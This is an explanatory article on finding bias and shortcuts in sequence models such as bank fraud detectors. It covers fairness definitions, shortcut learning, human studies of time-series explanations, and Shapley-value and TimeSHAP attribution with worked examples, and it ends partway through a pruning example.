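# Detecting bias in sequence models through explanations

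## Sequence models, bias and explanations

A sequence model is a machine-learning model whose input is an ordered series of events or measurements, such as the payments on a bank account, the readings of a hospital monitor or the words of a sentence. It uses this history to compute a score, such as the probability that a payment is fraudulent or that a patient will deteriorate. Banks and hospitals act on these scores, but a model can be accurate on average and still raise more false alarms about one group of people than about others, or owe its accuracy to an accident of how the data was collected.

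Explanation methods are one way to look for such faults. They divide a model's score among the parts of the input, so a person can check which parts raised it and which lowered it. Researchers designed several of the best-known methods for a single input, such as one image or one loan application. Dividing the score is more complicated when the input is a history of events.

### A history as a table

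A sequence can be pictured as a table with one row per event and one column per feature. An event is one time step of the sequence, a feature is one variable that has a value at every step, and a cell is the value of one feature at one event. Here is a fictional bank account:

| Time | Event type | New device | Failed attempts | Amount | Client's age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:10 | login | no | 0 | 0 | 71 |
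| Mon 09:12 | payment | no | 0 | 40 | 71 |
| Wed 22:41 | login | yes | 2 | 0 | 71 |
| Wed 22:44 | settings change | yes | 0 | 0 | 71 |
| Wed 22:52 | payment | yes | 0 | 900 | 71 |

The last three rows look like an account takeover, in which a criminal gets into someone else's account and moves the money out. *Multi-Stream Temporal Fusion for Financial Fraud Detection* (Dashti Moghaddam and Sciarrilli, 2026) describes a typical case: a failed login from a new device, a password reset, a transfer to an unfamiliar recipient and a refusal by the bank's risk system, all within 48 hours. No single event is anomalous, since people forget passwords, buy phones and pay new acquaintances. The evidence is in the order and spacing of the events.

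Working systems use wider tables. The detector in *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (2026) takes 10 features for a transaction and 18 for a session, including failed logins, password resets, newly added payees and the minutes since the previous event. The rows also arrive at irregular times and mix numbers with categories. *EBES* (Osin, Udovichenko and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for models of this kind, therefore distinguishes event sequences, such as the activity on a bank account, from time series, which are numerical readings taken at regular intervals, such as those from a thermometer.

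The older approach to detecting fraud reduces the table to totals, such as the number of failed logins in seven days, and passes them to boosted decision trees, which combine many small if-then rules. Dashti Moghaddam and Sciarrilli describe this approach as still the industry standard, but totals lose the order of events. On synthetic data for ten million bank users, the trees scored 0.74 on AUROC, while sequence models with a separate encoder for each kind of event scored 0.99 or close to it. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random fraudulent user above a random honest one. The gap is partly due to the data, which was designed to make the totals weak evidence.

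### Recurrent models and the hidden state

A recurrent model is a sequence model that reads one event at a time and carries a summary of the past forward. The numbers in which it keeps that summary are its hidden state. A toy version needs only one feature and one number of state:

h(t) = 0.5 h(t−1) + x(t)

Here x(t) is the input at step t, h(t) is the hidden state after that step, and the state starts at zero. Each step halves the old state and adds the new input. The final state is the score. The inputs 1, 0, 1 produce the states 1, 0.5 and 1.25, and the inputs 0, 0, 1 produce 0, 0 and 1. Both histories end with the same event, but their scores differ because the event two steps earlier in the first history still adds 0.25. The inputs 0, 0.5, 1 also end at 1.25, so the final state alone is not enough to recover the history.

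Real recurrent models keep a state made up of many numbers and learn from data how to update it. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a separate memory. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes it in plain language as making three soft decisions at each step, about what to keep, what to write and what to reveal. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a variant with roughly a quarter fewer parameters and comparable results on many tasks. A transformer keeps past events as separate entries and uses attention, a set of learned weights, to draw on those that matter for the current step. A state-space model carries a fixed-size state forward, as a recurrent model does, but takes its update rule from the mathematics of dynamical systems, in a form that computers can train in parallel.

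An experiment on language models that combine attention with a recurrent state gives some idea of what such a state holds. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let two models process a text, erased either the attention memory or the recurrent state, and then asked a question. With only the recurrent state left, the models could not look up a single value in a small dictionary, but they followed an earlier instruction about which language to use 70 to 80% as often as the intact models did. After a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", they often wrongly accepted "sleep" as one of the words. Some of the collapse may come from the unnatural condition of having half the memory erased, but the same division between the two memories appeared when the researchers combined intact memories from two different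 texts.

Recurrent models are still widely used, though transformers are gaining on them. *RiverFormer* (Ozer, Papp and colleagues, 2026) reports that operational river forecasting relies mainly on recurrent models, and *AIFL* (2026) uses an LSTM to forecast daily river flow worldwide. However, the transformer in *RiverFormer* outperformed an LSTM with the same data and computing budget. Osin and colleagues compared nine methods on bank, medical and retail histories and found that the best three all used GRUs. In *SOHET*, de Vries, Radha and de Jong (2026) describe a later transformer from Booking.com, also applied to fraud, that matched or beat the best of those results on six of eight tasks. Banking is moving toward large pretrained models of customer histories. *EventGPT* (Burakov, 2026) lists examples from Nubank, Revolut and Visa, and one that Starling Bank intends to deploy in 2027.

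Recurrence has returned to language models as one of several components. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven high-performing open-weight models in September 2026. Five of them, including Kimi K3 and three Qwen3.8 models, have layers with a recurrent state, and all eleven use some form of attention.

### Modelling faults, shortcuts and bias

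A modelling fault is any reliance or error that makes a model wrong or unfair in use, whether or not it concerns people. *AIFL* addresses a fault in models that predict river flow. Developers often train these models on reconstructions of past weather and then run them on weather forecasts, which have their own errors. This mismatch can make a flood warning inaccurate without putting any group of people at a disadvantage.

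A shortcut is a pattern that correlates with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Burakov found one while predicting churn, which he defined as a month without transactions from a previously active client. The transaction records stopped on 31 December 2022, so January 2023 contained no transactions, and 99.1% of its rows were labelled as churn, compared with 12.7 to 20.4% in other months. A model that could infer the month could predict these labels without any information about the client's behaviour, and the time since the client's first event revealed the month. One version of the model, trained on windows that kept the start of each history, had an AUROC of 0.910, and another, trained on windows cut at random, had 0.830. Both scored 0.93 once Burakov removed January, so the first version's apparent advantage came from identifying the month.

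The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces such patterns to two origins. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds, for example, appear more often in front of water, so a bird classifier can succeed by examining the background. Others come from sampling, as when every waterbird photograph in a collection happens to have a photographer's signature. The churn labels are of this second kind. Training discourages neither kind, because it rewards agreement with the labels regardless of how the model reaches it. A model tends to adopt a shortcut that is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant features.

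A model is biased when it systematically treats a group of people worse, for instance by raising more false alarms about them. False alarms are usually measured by the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the model wrongly flags. If a detector's rate is 3% for older clients and 1% for younger ones, older clients have legitimate payments blocked three times as often. A bias audit compares a model's errors between groups using known outcomes. One such audit found a disparity of this kind in the takeover detector examined in *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021).

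Shortcuts and biases can coincide, since a shortcut that tracks a group will harm or favour that group. But a bias can also arise without a shortcut, because the training data contain few examples of the people concerned.

### Three senses of bias

People may mean different things when they call a model biased, and a model can be biased in one sense but not in another. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) sets out the main positions.

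One complaint is that the model uses a protected attribute, a trait such as age, sex or race on which unequal treatment is suspect or unlawful. The corresponding rule is that two people who differ only in protected attributes must receive the same decision. Deleting the age column formally satisfies this rule for age, but a history may still contain proxies, which are inputs or patterns of inputs from which someone can infer the attribute. In one task from the benchmark of Osin and colleagues, the best models used only card transactions to predict which of four equally common age groups a client belonged to. They were right about 63% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

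Another complaint is that a model's error rates differ between groups, whatever inputs it uses. The corresponding fairness criterion requires groups to have equal false positive rates, or equal false negative rates (the share of harmful cases that the model misses). *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) calls this criterion intuitive but adds that counterexamples abound. The main difficulty is that error rates can differ between groups even when the model treats people with equal risk equally. Suppose a bank knows every client's true risk of account takeover and flags all accounts with a risk of 10% or more. Among 1,000 younger clients, 10 have a risk of 20% and the rest have no risk. Among 1,000 older clients, 50 have a risk of 20% and the rest have no risk. The bank flags 10 younger and 50 older clients, of whom on average 8 and 40 turn out to be harmless. The false positive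 rates are then 8 in 998 (0.8%) for younger clients and 40 in 990 (4%) for older clients, a fivefold difference. Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss this effect as infra-marginality and warn that forcing the rates to be equal can mean misclassifying people on purpose.

The remaining sense of bias is unequal treatment that no real difference in risk justifies. American employment and housing law contains a version of it. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion, because the rule shut out many black employees and had little relation to job performance. A model can be biased in this sense without using any protected attribute. Women reoffend violently less often than men with similar criminal records, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates the danger from women. Wisconsin therefore uses separate tools for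 men and women.

Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer this last standard, under which people of similar risk receive similar treatment. It is hard to apply in practice because nobody observes true risk, and the labels that stand in for it can themselves be biased, as arrest records are when police arrest one group more readily for the same offence. Error rates require only decisions and recorded outcomes, so they are the natural starting point for an audit. However, a gap in error rates between groups still needs an explanation before anyone can call it unjustified.

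### Attributions and baselines

An attribution is a number that indicates how much a feature, event or cell contributed to a prediction. Methods commonly compute it by estimating what the score would have been without that part of the input. Most models cannot accept a missing value, so the method replaces the real value with an uninformative one, called a baseline. Common baselines are zero and the average value in the training data.

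The baseline defines what it means to remove an event. The toy model shows how much attributions depend on this choice, even when the model and the history stay the same. With the inputs 1, 0, 1 and a baseline of zero, replacing the first event lowers the score from 1.25 to 1, so its attribution is 0.25. The last event has an attribution of 1 and the middle event has 0. With an average value of 0.5 as the baseline, replacing the middle event raises the score to 1.5, so its attribution is −0.25. The first event's attribution falls to 0.125 and the last event's to 0.5.

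Four families of methods produce most explanations of sequence models:

- Perturbation methods replace parts of the input and measure how the score changes; they include Shapley values, which average over many combinations of replaced parts, and TimeSHAP, which extends them to sequences.
- Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the score is to a small change in each cell.
- Relevance propagation starts from the score and passes it back through the layers of the network, dividing it by set rules until it reaches the inputs.
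- Attention methods treat a model's attention weights as a measure of how much each event mattered.

Perturbation methods do not need access to a model's internals, so a bank can use them even when it can only send inputs to a vendor's system and receive scores. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) notes that these methods must run the model many times, which requires substantial computation. For time series, gradient and perturbation methods typically give one attribution score for each variable at each time step. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) argues that these scores lack temporal structure, so a patient's slow decline over six hours appears as many separate scores.

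An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model relies on, and an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes the faithfulness of attention weights as still disputed. Even a faithful attribution to a client's age would show only that the model uses a protected attribute. Testing whether older clients get more false alarms, and whether their real risk explains the difference, requires data on outcomes, which an attribution does not contain.

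## Why faults in sequence models are hard to see

A bank that suspects a fault in its account-takeover detector can inspect a blocked payment, study an explanation of the model's score, or check accuracy on test data. All three can look normal even when the model is faulty. Some reasons for this apply to any machine-learning model, while others arise only when the input is a history of events.

### A cause in the hidden state

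A recurrent model can give an ordinary event a high score because of the events before it. In the toy model described earlier, the histories 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1 end with the same event but score 1.25 and 1. A bank that blocks any payment scoring above 1.2 would block the last payment in the first history but not in the second, and an analyst who compares only those two payments would find no reason for the difference. Inspecting a real model's state does not help much either, because the numbers in it have no labels.

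Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, traced a real fault to the hidden state. Several recurrent language models became much worse at predicting text beyond the length used in training. Words late in a long text are much like words near its start, so the current input could not explain the failure, but the state had changed. In one model trained on stretches of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), the numbers in the state were spread almost twice as widely at token 8,192 as at token 2,048, which meant the model was relying on states that had not occurred in training.

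The fix supports this diagnosis. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu briefly continued the training, starting the model from states it might reach in a long text, such as the final state of a different text. After about 500 extra steps, or 0.1% of the original training, models trained on texts of 2,000 tokens could handle texts of 128,000. The states were mostly larger after this training than before, so the models had originally failed because the states were unfamiliar, not because they were large.

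The same researchers measured the influence of early tokens by comparing a model's predictions from a whole text with its predictions from the recent part alone. In the failing models, leaving out the earliest tokens changed the predictions a great deal, although tokens that far back should hardly matter. These experiments used text, but a fraud detector trained on short histories could have the same problem with long-standing clients, and it would not be visible in any single payment.

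### Reading a history is harder than reading a picture

For one client, a detector with 18 features per session has 3,600 cells after 200 sessions, and a cell-level explanation gives a number for each. *Interactive Visualization for Explaining Value-level Feature Attribution in Event Prediction with RNNs* (Wang, Wang and Ma, 2020) presents a tool for hospital records with 1.2 million events, designed partly because explaining one patient at a time can miss patterns that many patients share.

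Sequences are hard to read partly because most contain no familiar objects. The number of cells cannot be the whole problem, since even a small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 of them, and people see a dog in it at once. *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (Marti-Perez, Håvardstun et al., 2025) describes time series as unintuitive for humans, unlike text and images, and the survey *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026) takes a similar view. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (Peter, Gumpfer et al., 2026) notes an exception. Cardiologists can read an electrocardiogram because medicine has defined the patterns that matter and they are visible in the curve. The sound wave of a spoken digit has no such patterns, even for an expert. A bank history probably falls in between, since an analyst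 can understand each row but is not trained to spot patterns across 200 of them.

The best controlled evidence comes from Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They showed 200 people jagged curves of 200 time points, each with a small hidden peak or valley. A simulated AI classified each curve as containing a peak or a valley, and a heatmap highlighted the stretch it had used. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more, with the heatmap still visible.

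| Overlap of heatmap with the true stretch | Mean accuracy (chance is 50%) | Named the correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 63% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 |

Even with a perfect heatmap, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, and many of the rest were close to guessing. Some curves may have been ambiguous even to someone who knew the rule, so perhaps nobody could have scored 100%, but the rule was much simpler than anything a bank's detector is likely to use. The participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. At 70% overlap, where accuracy was barely above chance, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

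People did better in a comparable experiment with pictures. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used a model that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After three rounds of practice, participants who had studied the most useful heatmaps correctly predicted 84% of the model's answers on new images shown without heatmaps, compared with 63% for those who had seen no explanations. The two experiments differ in too many ways for the gap between 84% and 69% to measure how much easier pictures are than series. One likely reason for the gap is that participants could recognise snow once a heatmap had pointed it out. Baer and colleagues chose curves because intuition can make up for a poor explanation of an image.

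Other studies suggest that people can learn something about a model from series if its behaviour is simple or the presentation is good. In *INSIGHTS*, Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026) showed 103 students six examples of a stock forecaster that repeated the previous price with some noise. The students then had to pick its forecast from each set of three. They were right 77% or 68% of the time, depending on how the examples were selected, compared with 33% for guessing. However, the researchers recruited science and engineering students and excluded people who could not read graphs well.

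The same project interviewed three intensive-care clinicians about a model that predicted heart rate. One noticed that the model relied on the three most recent readings, which matched how it had been built. But the clinicians called the model good and trustworthy whichever examples they saw, including a random selection that rarely gave them any insight. Three interviews are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to treat an expert's approval as a test of a model.

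Written explanations may help in some cases. In a study with 20 people, Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn typical series into written rules. The rules were useful when the classes differed clearly in one place, but much less so when they differed in their trends. The reader's background also seems to matter, though not always as expected. In *TSFeatLIME*, a study of forecasting explanations with 160 participants, people without a computer science background benefited more.

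This is limited evidence for general conclusions. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found some form of human evaluation in 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%. None of the user studies described here asked people to find an unfair pattern in bank histories.

### Faults with no place in time

Most explanations of a sequence highlight cells or events, but some faults lie elsewhere, such as in the order of events or the gaps between them. Suppose a detector reacts to a payment followed by a settings change, although only the reverse order is typical of a takeover. Both orders contain the same two rows, so a heatmap that colours both does not show which order raised the score. Similarly, if a client who usually logs in every day disappears for three weeks, the heatmap has no rows to colour for those weeks.

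A score can also depend on the length of a history. If every input to the toy model is 1, the state is 1.5 after two events and 1.875 after four. A threshold of 1.6 would separate short histories from long ones even though all their events are identical. With a baseline of zero, the attributions for the longer history are 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. These look like the attributions of a model that gives the most weight to recent events, and they don't show the effect of length.

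Baillargeon, Cossette and Lamontagne (2022), in *Preventing RNN from Using Sequence Length as a Feature*, wanted to know which risk factors made an insurance claim catastrophic, but found that their recurrent model relied heavily on sequence length. Catastrophic claims contained about 300 documents on average and benign ones about 50. To isolate the effect, they trained LSTMs on sequences of random numbers, so only length could distinguish the classes. When both classes had an average length of 10, accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. It rose to 71% with averages of 10 and 13, and to 100% with 10 and 100.

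If a model classifies sequences of random numbers by their length, an attribution method will still divide the score among the numbers, because it can only assign credit to parts of the input. *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks* (2022) reports that transformers can also learn to rely on length, and warns that explanations are worse when the main feature is not in the text.

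A fault may also involve a frequency, which is how fast a signal repeats. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) built a small network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It separated waves of about one cycle per second from waves of about four. A heatmap over time highlighted points at regular intervals along the wave, but it was unclear how these related to the answer. When they computed the attributions over frequencies instead, only the one-cycle or the four-cycle component stood out.

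Peter and colleagues found the same with recorded speech. They trained a model to tell female from male speakers saying "nine", and it made no errors on the test recordings. In the explanation over time, the relevant points were scattered across the peaks of the sound wave. In the explanation over frequency, they were concentrated in the usual pitch ranges of female voices (165 to 255 cycles per second) and male voices (90 to 155). Of the 51 explanation methods in the six software packages they reviewed, only one could produce explanations of this kind for a time series. In both experiments, the researchers also knew in advance to look at frequency, but an auditor may not.

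### Test data that share the fault

Developers usually split one dataset into training and test sets, so a shortcut that works on the training data also works on the test data and raises the model's test score. The churn model described earlier gained its apparent advantage this way, from a month in which nearly all the labels were the same.

Baillargeon and colleagues produced the effect deliberately with Amazon reviews. From the training data they removed the shorter negative reviews and the longer positive ones, so that every negative review had at least 90 tokens and every positive one at most 79. They then tested the resulting model on several sets of reviews:

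| Test reviews | Trained on all reviews | Trained on reviews with the length gap |
|---|---|---|
| Same length gap as in the altered training data | 95% | 100% |
| Original mix of lengths | 95% | 53% |
| Lengths reversed (long positive, short negative) | 94% | 7% |

A developer with only the first set of test reviews would have chosen the faulty model, because it scored higher. Its 7% accuracy on the second set is far worse than guessing, because it treated long reviews as negative and short ones as positive, and in this set the opposite was true. To rule out other causes, the researchers shortened the long positive reviews and lengthened the short negative ones by repeating their text. This added no information, but accuracy rose from 7% to 90%.

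The length gap in the insurance claims was real, unlike the artificial one in the reviews. Serious claims generate paperwork, so length might even seem a legitimate clue to seriousness. But a model that relies on length could miss a serious claim filed yesterday, because it is still short. A test set of old, completed claims would not contain this case.

Some shortcuts show up as low accuracy in ordinary testing. In *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, Schlegel and Keim suspected that a model for detecting faults from sensor data had learned to check whether values stayed in a certain range. The model was right 99% of the time on the training data but only 70% on the test data. Shortcuts are harder to detect when they work on all the data the developer has.

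### How an average hides a group

An overall error rate can look acceptable while one group bears most of the errors. In an invented example, a detector processes 100,000 harmless payments, of which 10,000 are by older clients. It mistakenly flags 1,000 of the 100,000 payments, so its overall false positive rate is 1%.

| Group | Harmless payments | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
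| Older clients | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |
| Other clients | 90,000 | 600 | 0.67% |
| All clients | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

Older clients' rate is six times that of other clients, but they make so few of the payments that it barely affects the overall rate. If the bank cut their rate to 0.67%, the overall rate would fall only from 1% to 0.67%. Anyone watching the overall rate could mistake this for a minor technical improvement.

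The errors also accumulate because a bank scores the same client repeatedly. If errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm over n harmless payments is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is the false positive rate. At a rate of 4% per payment, an older client has about an 87% chance of at least one false alarm over 50 payments, compared with 28% for another client.

Independence is a strong assumption, particularly for a recurrent model. Whatever caused one false alarm may remain in the hidden state, or may be a habit that the client repeats. In the extreme case, the detector would flag every payment by 4% of older clients, who could hardly use their accounts, and none by the rest. Older clients would average two false alarms each in both cases, so the rate per payment doesn't show whether false alarms are spread across many clients or concentrated on a few.

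Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models*, compared errors for men and women on two synthetic sets of card transactions. Differences in false positive rates looked insignificant at first because all the rates were low, but significant bias appeared once the researchers divided each difference by the larger rate. They treated anything above 0.05 as significant. For the invented detector, the plain difference is 0.04 − 0.0067, or about 0.033, which is below that threshold. Dividing it by 0.04 gives 0.83, which is well above it. The researchers also recommend judging fairness per cardholder, for instance over the last 100 transactions, because single transactions can hide the cumulative effect.

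### Which difficulties are peculiar to sequences

Faults can also be hard to see in models that use images or ordinary tables, so it is fair to ask whether sequences deserve special treatment. The husky model relied on the background of photographs, and a test set with the same backgrounds would not have exposed this. Heatmaps of images do not always help either. When Colin and colleagues used a set of photographs, half of which the model had misclassified, none of the six methods they tested improved people's predictions overall. Kamalaruban and colleagues audited fraud models that were decision trees working on a plain table of summary features, and the averages still concealed a bias.

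This objection is correct about test data and averages. Both problems can occur with any kind of input, and the remedies are the same: test data from a different source, and error rates for each group. Errors also accumulate because the same person is scored repeatedly, which a bank can do with a table of totals too. With a sequence model, however, one error may also make the next more likely, because both scores use the same history.

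Explanations are usually harder to read for sequences than for images. People can often recognise what a heatmap highlights in a photograph, but usually not in a bank history. Frequency is also easier to recognise in images, where people can see it as fine or coarse texture. The difference is a matter of degree, since a layperson may find an unfamiliar medical image as opaque as a sensor reading, and a cardiologist can easily read an electrocardiogram.

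The hidden state and faults involving the order of events, the gaps between them and the length of the history exist only where there is a history. A model that scores one loan application from a fixed form has no earlier events to carry forward. Only recurrent models carry a hidden state from one event to the next. A transformer keeps past events as separate entries, which in principle makes it easier to trace a score to one of them, but an old event or the length of the history can still affect the score. To detect these faults, an explanation method has to divide credit among past events as well as the latest one, so applying a single-input method to the latest event is not enough.

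## How credit for a prediction is divided over a sequence

Suppose a detector reads a history of two events, a settings change and then a payment, and gives it a score of 0.80. An analyst can measure what each event contributed by replacing one or both with a baseline and running the model again. Here are invented scores for the four combinations:

| Settings change (older) | Payment (current) | Score |
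|---|---|---|
| baseline | baseline | 0.05 |
| real | baseline | 0.10 |
| baseline | real | 0.25 |
| real | real | 0.80 |

The two events together raise the score by 0.75. The settings change alone raises it by 0.05 and the payment alone by 0.20, so the remaining 0.50 appears only when both are present. A method that gives each event a single attribution needs a rule for dividing this 0.50.

### The Shapley value

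The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In an explanation, the players are parts of the input, such as events, and the payoff is the score. A coalition is a set of players that keep their real values while the others take baseline values.

The Shapley method adds the players one at a time and credits each with the change in the score when it joins. This change depends on which players joined earlier, so a player's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. These orders are unrelated to time, so the payment can join first even though it happened last.

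| Order of joining | Credit to settings change | Credit to payment |
|---|---|---|
| Settings change, payment | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 |
| Payment, settings change | 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 | 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The averages add up to 0.75. Each event gets what it adds alone plus half of the joint 0.50. For m players, where v(S) is the score when only coalition S is present, the Shapley value of player i is

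φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in it. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The credits add up to the total, players who make the same difference to every coalition get the same credit, a player who never makes a difference gets nothing, and the credits for the sum of two games are the sums of the credits. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proves a similar result for explanations that consist of a base score plus one number per input. Only Shapley values add up to the model's score, give nothing to missing inputs, and never give an input less credit when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

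The condition about players who make no difference helps in a search for bias. If a detector ignores the client's age, the exact attribution to age is zero, so a nonzero exact attribution shows that the detector uses age. But an attribution of zero doesn't show that the detector ignores age, because a client whose age equals the baseline also gets zero, however heavily the detector relies on age.

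Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit this way. In one task, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had only one of two symptoms, fever or cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if the patient had neither. The first symptom added raises the score by 5 and the second lowers it by 3, so each symptom has a Shapley value of 1, its average contribution over the two possible orders. Participants knew how the score worked, and their answers agreed with Shapley values much better than with rival methods. People can check the division themselves with two symptoms, which is hardly possible with 200 events.

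A single number per event also fails to show how events interact. A model that added 0.30 for a settings change and 0.45 for a payment would have the same attributions as the detector in the example, even though the combination would have no extra effect on its score. To see whether the combination matters, an analyst has to look at the four scores.

### Three ways to treat the past

Lundberg and Lee designed KernelSHAP, their method for estimating Shapley values, for a single list of features. A recurrent model also has a hidden state, and Bento and colleagues describe three ways to deal with it.

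One method freezes the hidden state and changes only the current event. In the example, the settings change then stays in place, so the method compares only the scores of 0.10 and 0.80. The payment gets 0.70 of the credit and the settings change gets none. The starting score and the credit still add up to the final score, because the starting score now includes the older event's influence. But an analyst would conclude that the payment looked fraudulent by itself, when it scores only 0.25 without the settings change. Other researchers had used this method to explain a model that predicted deaths in intensive care.

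Another method treats the hidden state as one extra feature, which takes either its real value or an uninformative one. With two events, this can give the same result as the Shapley calculation above, 0.30 and 0.45, because the state summarises only one earlier event. With 200 events, it gives a single number for the first 199, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. It also splits the credit for features that recur. The client's age at the current event gets its own attribution, while the influence of the same age at earlier events is included in the attribution for the state.

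TimeSHAP takes the remaining approach: it changes the history itself and reruns the model from the start to recompute its hidden state. It can therefore assign an attribution to every past event and to every feature across the whole history. This requires much more computation, since each additional event doubles the number of coalitions. It also requires many artificial histories, some unlike anything in the training data.

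### Switching off features, events and cells

TimeSHAP arranges the history as a matrix X with one row per feature and one column per event, which is the earlier bank table transposed. The baseline is a matrix B of the same size. Each row of B repeats that feature's average value in the training data, so B describes a client who had the same average event every time. A coalition is a list z of ones and zeros, where one means "keep the real value" and zero means "use the baseline".

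| Attributions for | Perturbed history | Effect of a zero |
|---|---|---|
| Features | D(z) X + (I − D(z)) B | One feature takes its average value at every event |
| Events | X D(z) + B (I − D(z)) | Every feature of one event takes its average value |
| Cells | Z ⊙ X + (J − Z) ⊙ B | One feature takes its average value at one event |

D(z) is a matrix with z on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, I is the identity matrix, and J is a matrix of ones. For cells, the coalition is a matrix Z, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices cell by cell.

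In the earlier bank table, switching off the client's age would replace 71 with the average age in all five events, so age gets a single attribution for the whole history. Switching off Wednesday's settings change would replace all of that event's features, but the age of 71 would remain in the other four events. Switching off every feature or every event turns the history into B, so the feature attributions and the event attributions add up to the same total.

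An event that is switched off stays in the history, so the history keeps its length. The model's score for B, called the base score, can therefore include an effect of length like the one in the toy model. TimeSHAP divides only the difference between the real score and the base score, so no event gets credit for that effect.

Replacing absent values with averages is itself an approximation. Lundberg and Lee define a coalition's score as the model's expected output given the values that are present. They derive the use of averages by assuming that the features are independent and the model is linear. A recurrent fraud detector generally satisfies neither assumption. For example, switching off the amount would give every login an average amount, although logins have no amount. *GRAIL* (2026) criticises replacement by the mean because it produces inputs outside the range of real data. *Local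 Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues more generally that KernelSHAP is correct only relative to the way absent inputs are filled in.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared the average with zero as a baseline. Across five datasets, including recordings of gestures, eye movements and starlight, the two usually did equally well, though the average was better in some cases. This is mildly reassuring about TimeSHAP, but zero and the average are both single artificial inputs and may share a weakness. None of the datasets consisted of bank events, where a zero can mean something definite, such as no failed logins.

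### KernelSHAP's weighted fit

The Shapley formula requires a score for every coalition, and there are 2^m of them. KernelSHAP instead fits a simple additive model g to the scores of a sample:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₘzₘ

It chooses the weights w that minimise the sum of π(z) × [ f(h(z)) − g(z) ]², where h(z) is the perturbed history, f is the model and π(z) is the importance of coalition z in the fit:

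π(z) = (m − 1) / [ C(m, |z|) × |z| × (m − |z|) ]

Here |z| is the number of players present and C(m, |z|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that with this π and every coalition included, the fitted weights are exactly the Shapley values.

The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, so g must match the model's score for both. In the two-event example, this fixes w₀ at 0.05 and requires w₁ + w₂ = 0.75. Matching the other two coalitions exactly would require w₁ = 0.05 and w₂ = 0.20, which add up to only 0.25. Because those two coalitions have equal weights, the best fit raises w₁ and w₂ by 0.25 each, which again gives 0.30 and 0.45.

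With more players, the weights differ greatly. With 14 events, a coalition that contains only one event, or all but one, has 924 times the weight of a coalition of seven. These extreme coalitions most directly show what a single event does, either by itself or as an addition to all the rest.

### Pruning old events

In the takeover study, Bento and colleagues allowed up to 32,000 coalitions per explanation. That is enough to cover every coalition of 14 events, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384, but not of 15. The median history in a random sample of 1,000 flagged sequences had 138.5 events, and 139 events have about 7 × 10⁴¹ coalitions. TimeSHAP therefore looks for a block of old events that it can treat as a single player. The pruning algorithm takes a history of l events, the model and a tolerance η, and works as follows:

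1. Start with i = l − 1 and reduce it by one on each pass. Events 1 to i form the old block, and the later events form the recent block. On the first pass, the recent block contains only the current event.
2. List the four coalitions of the two blocks: neither, recent only, old only and both.
3. Run KernelSHAP on these four coalitions to get an attribution w₁ for the old block and w₂ for the recent one. With only two players, the values are exact.
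4. Check whether w₁, ignoring its sign, is smaller than η.
5. If it is, stop and return i. TimeSHAP treats events 1 to i as one player from then on.
6. If no split passes the check, return 0 and prune nothing.

Each pass repeats the calculation from the two-event example, with blocks in place of events. The toy model shows how the loop ends. Suppose a history has six events with an input of 1, the baseline is zero and η is 0.1:

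| Old block | Attribution of old block | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Events 1–5 | 0.969 | continue |
| Events 1–4 | 0.469 | continue |
| Events 1–3 | 0.219 | continue |
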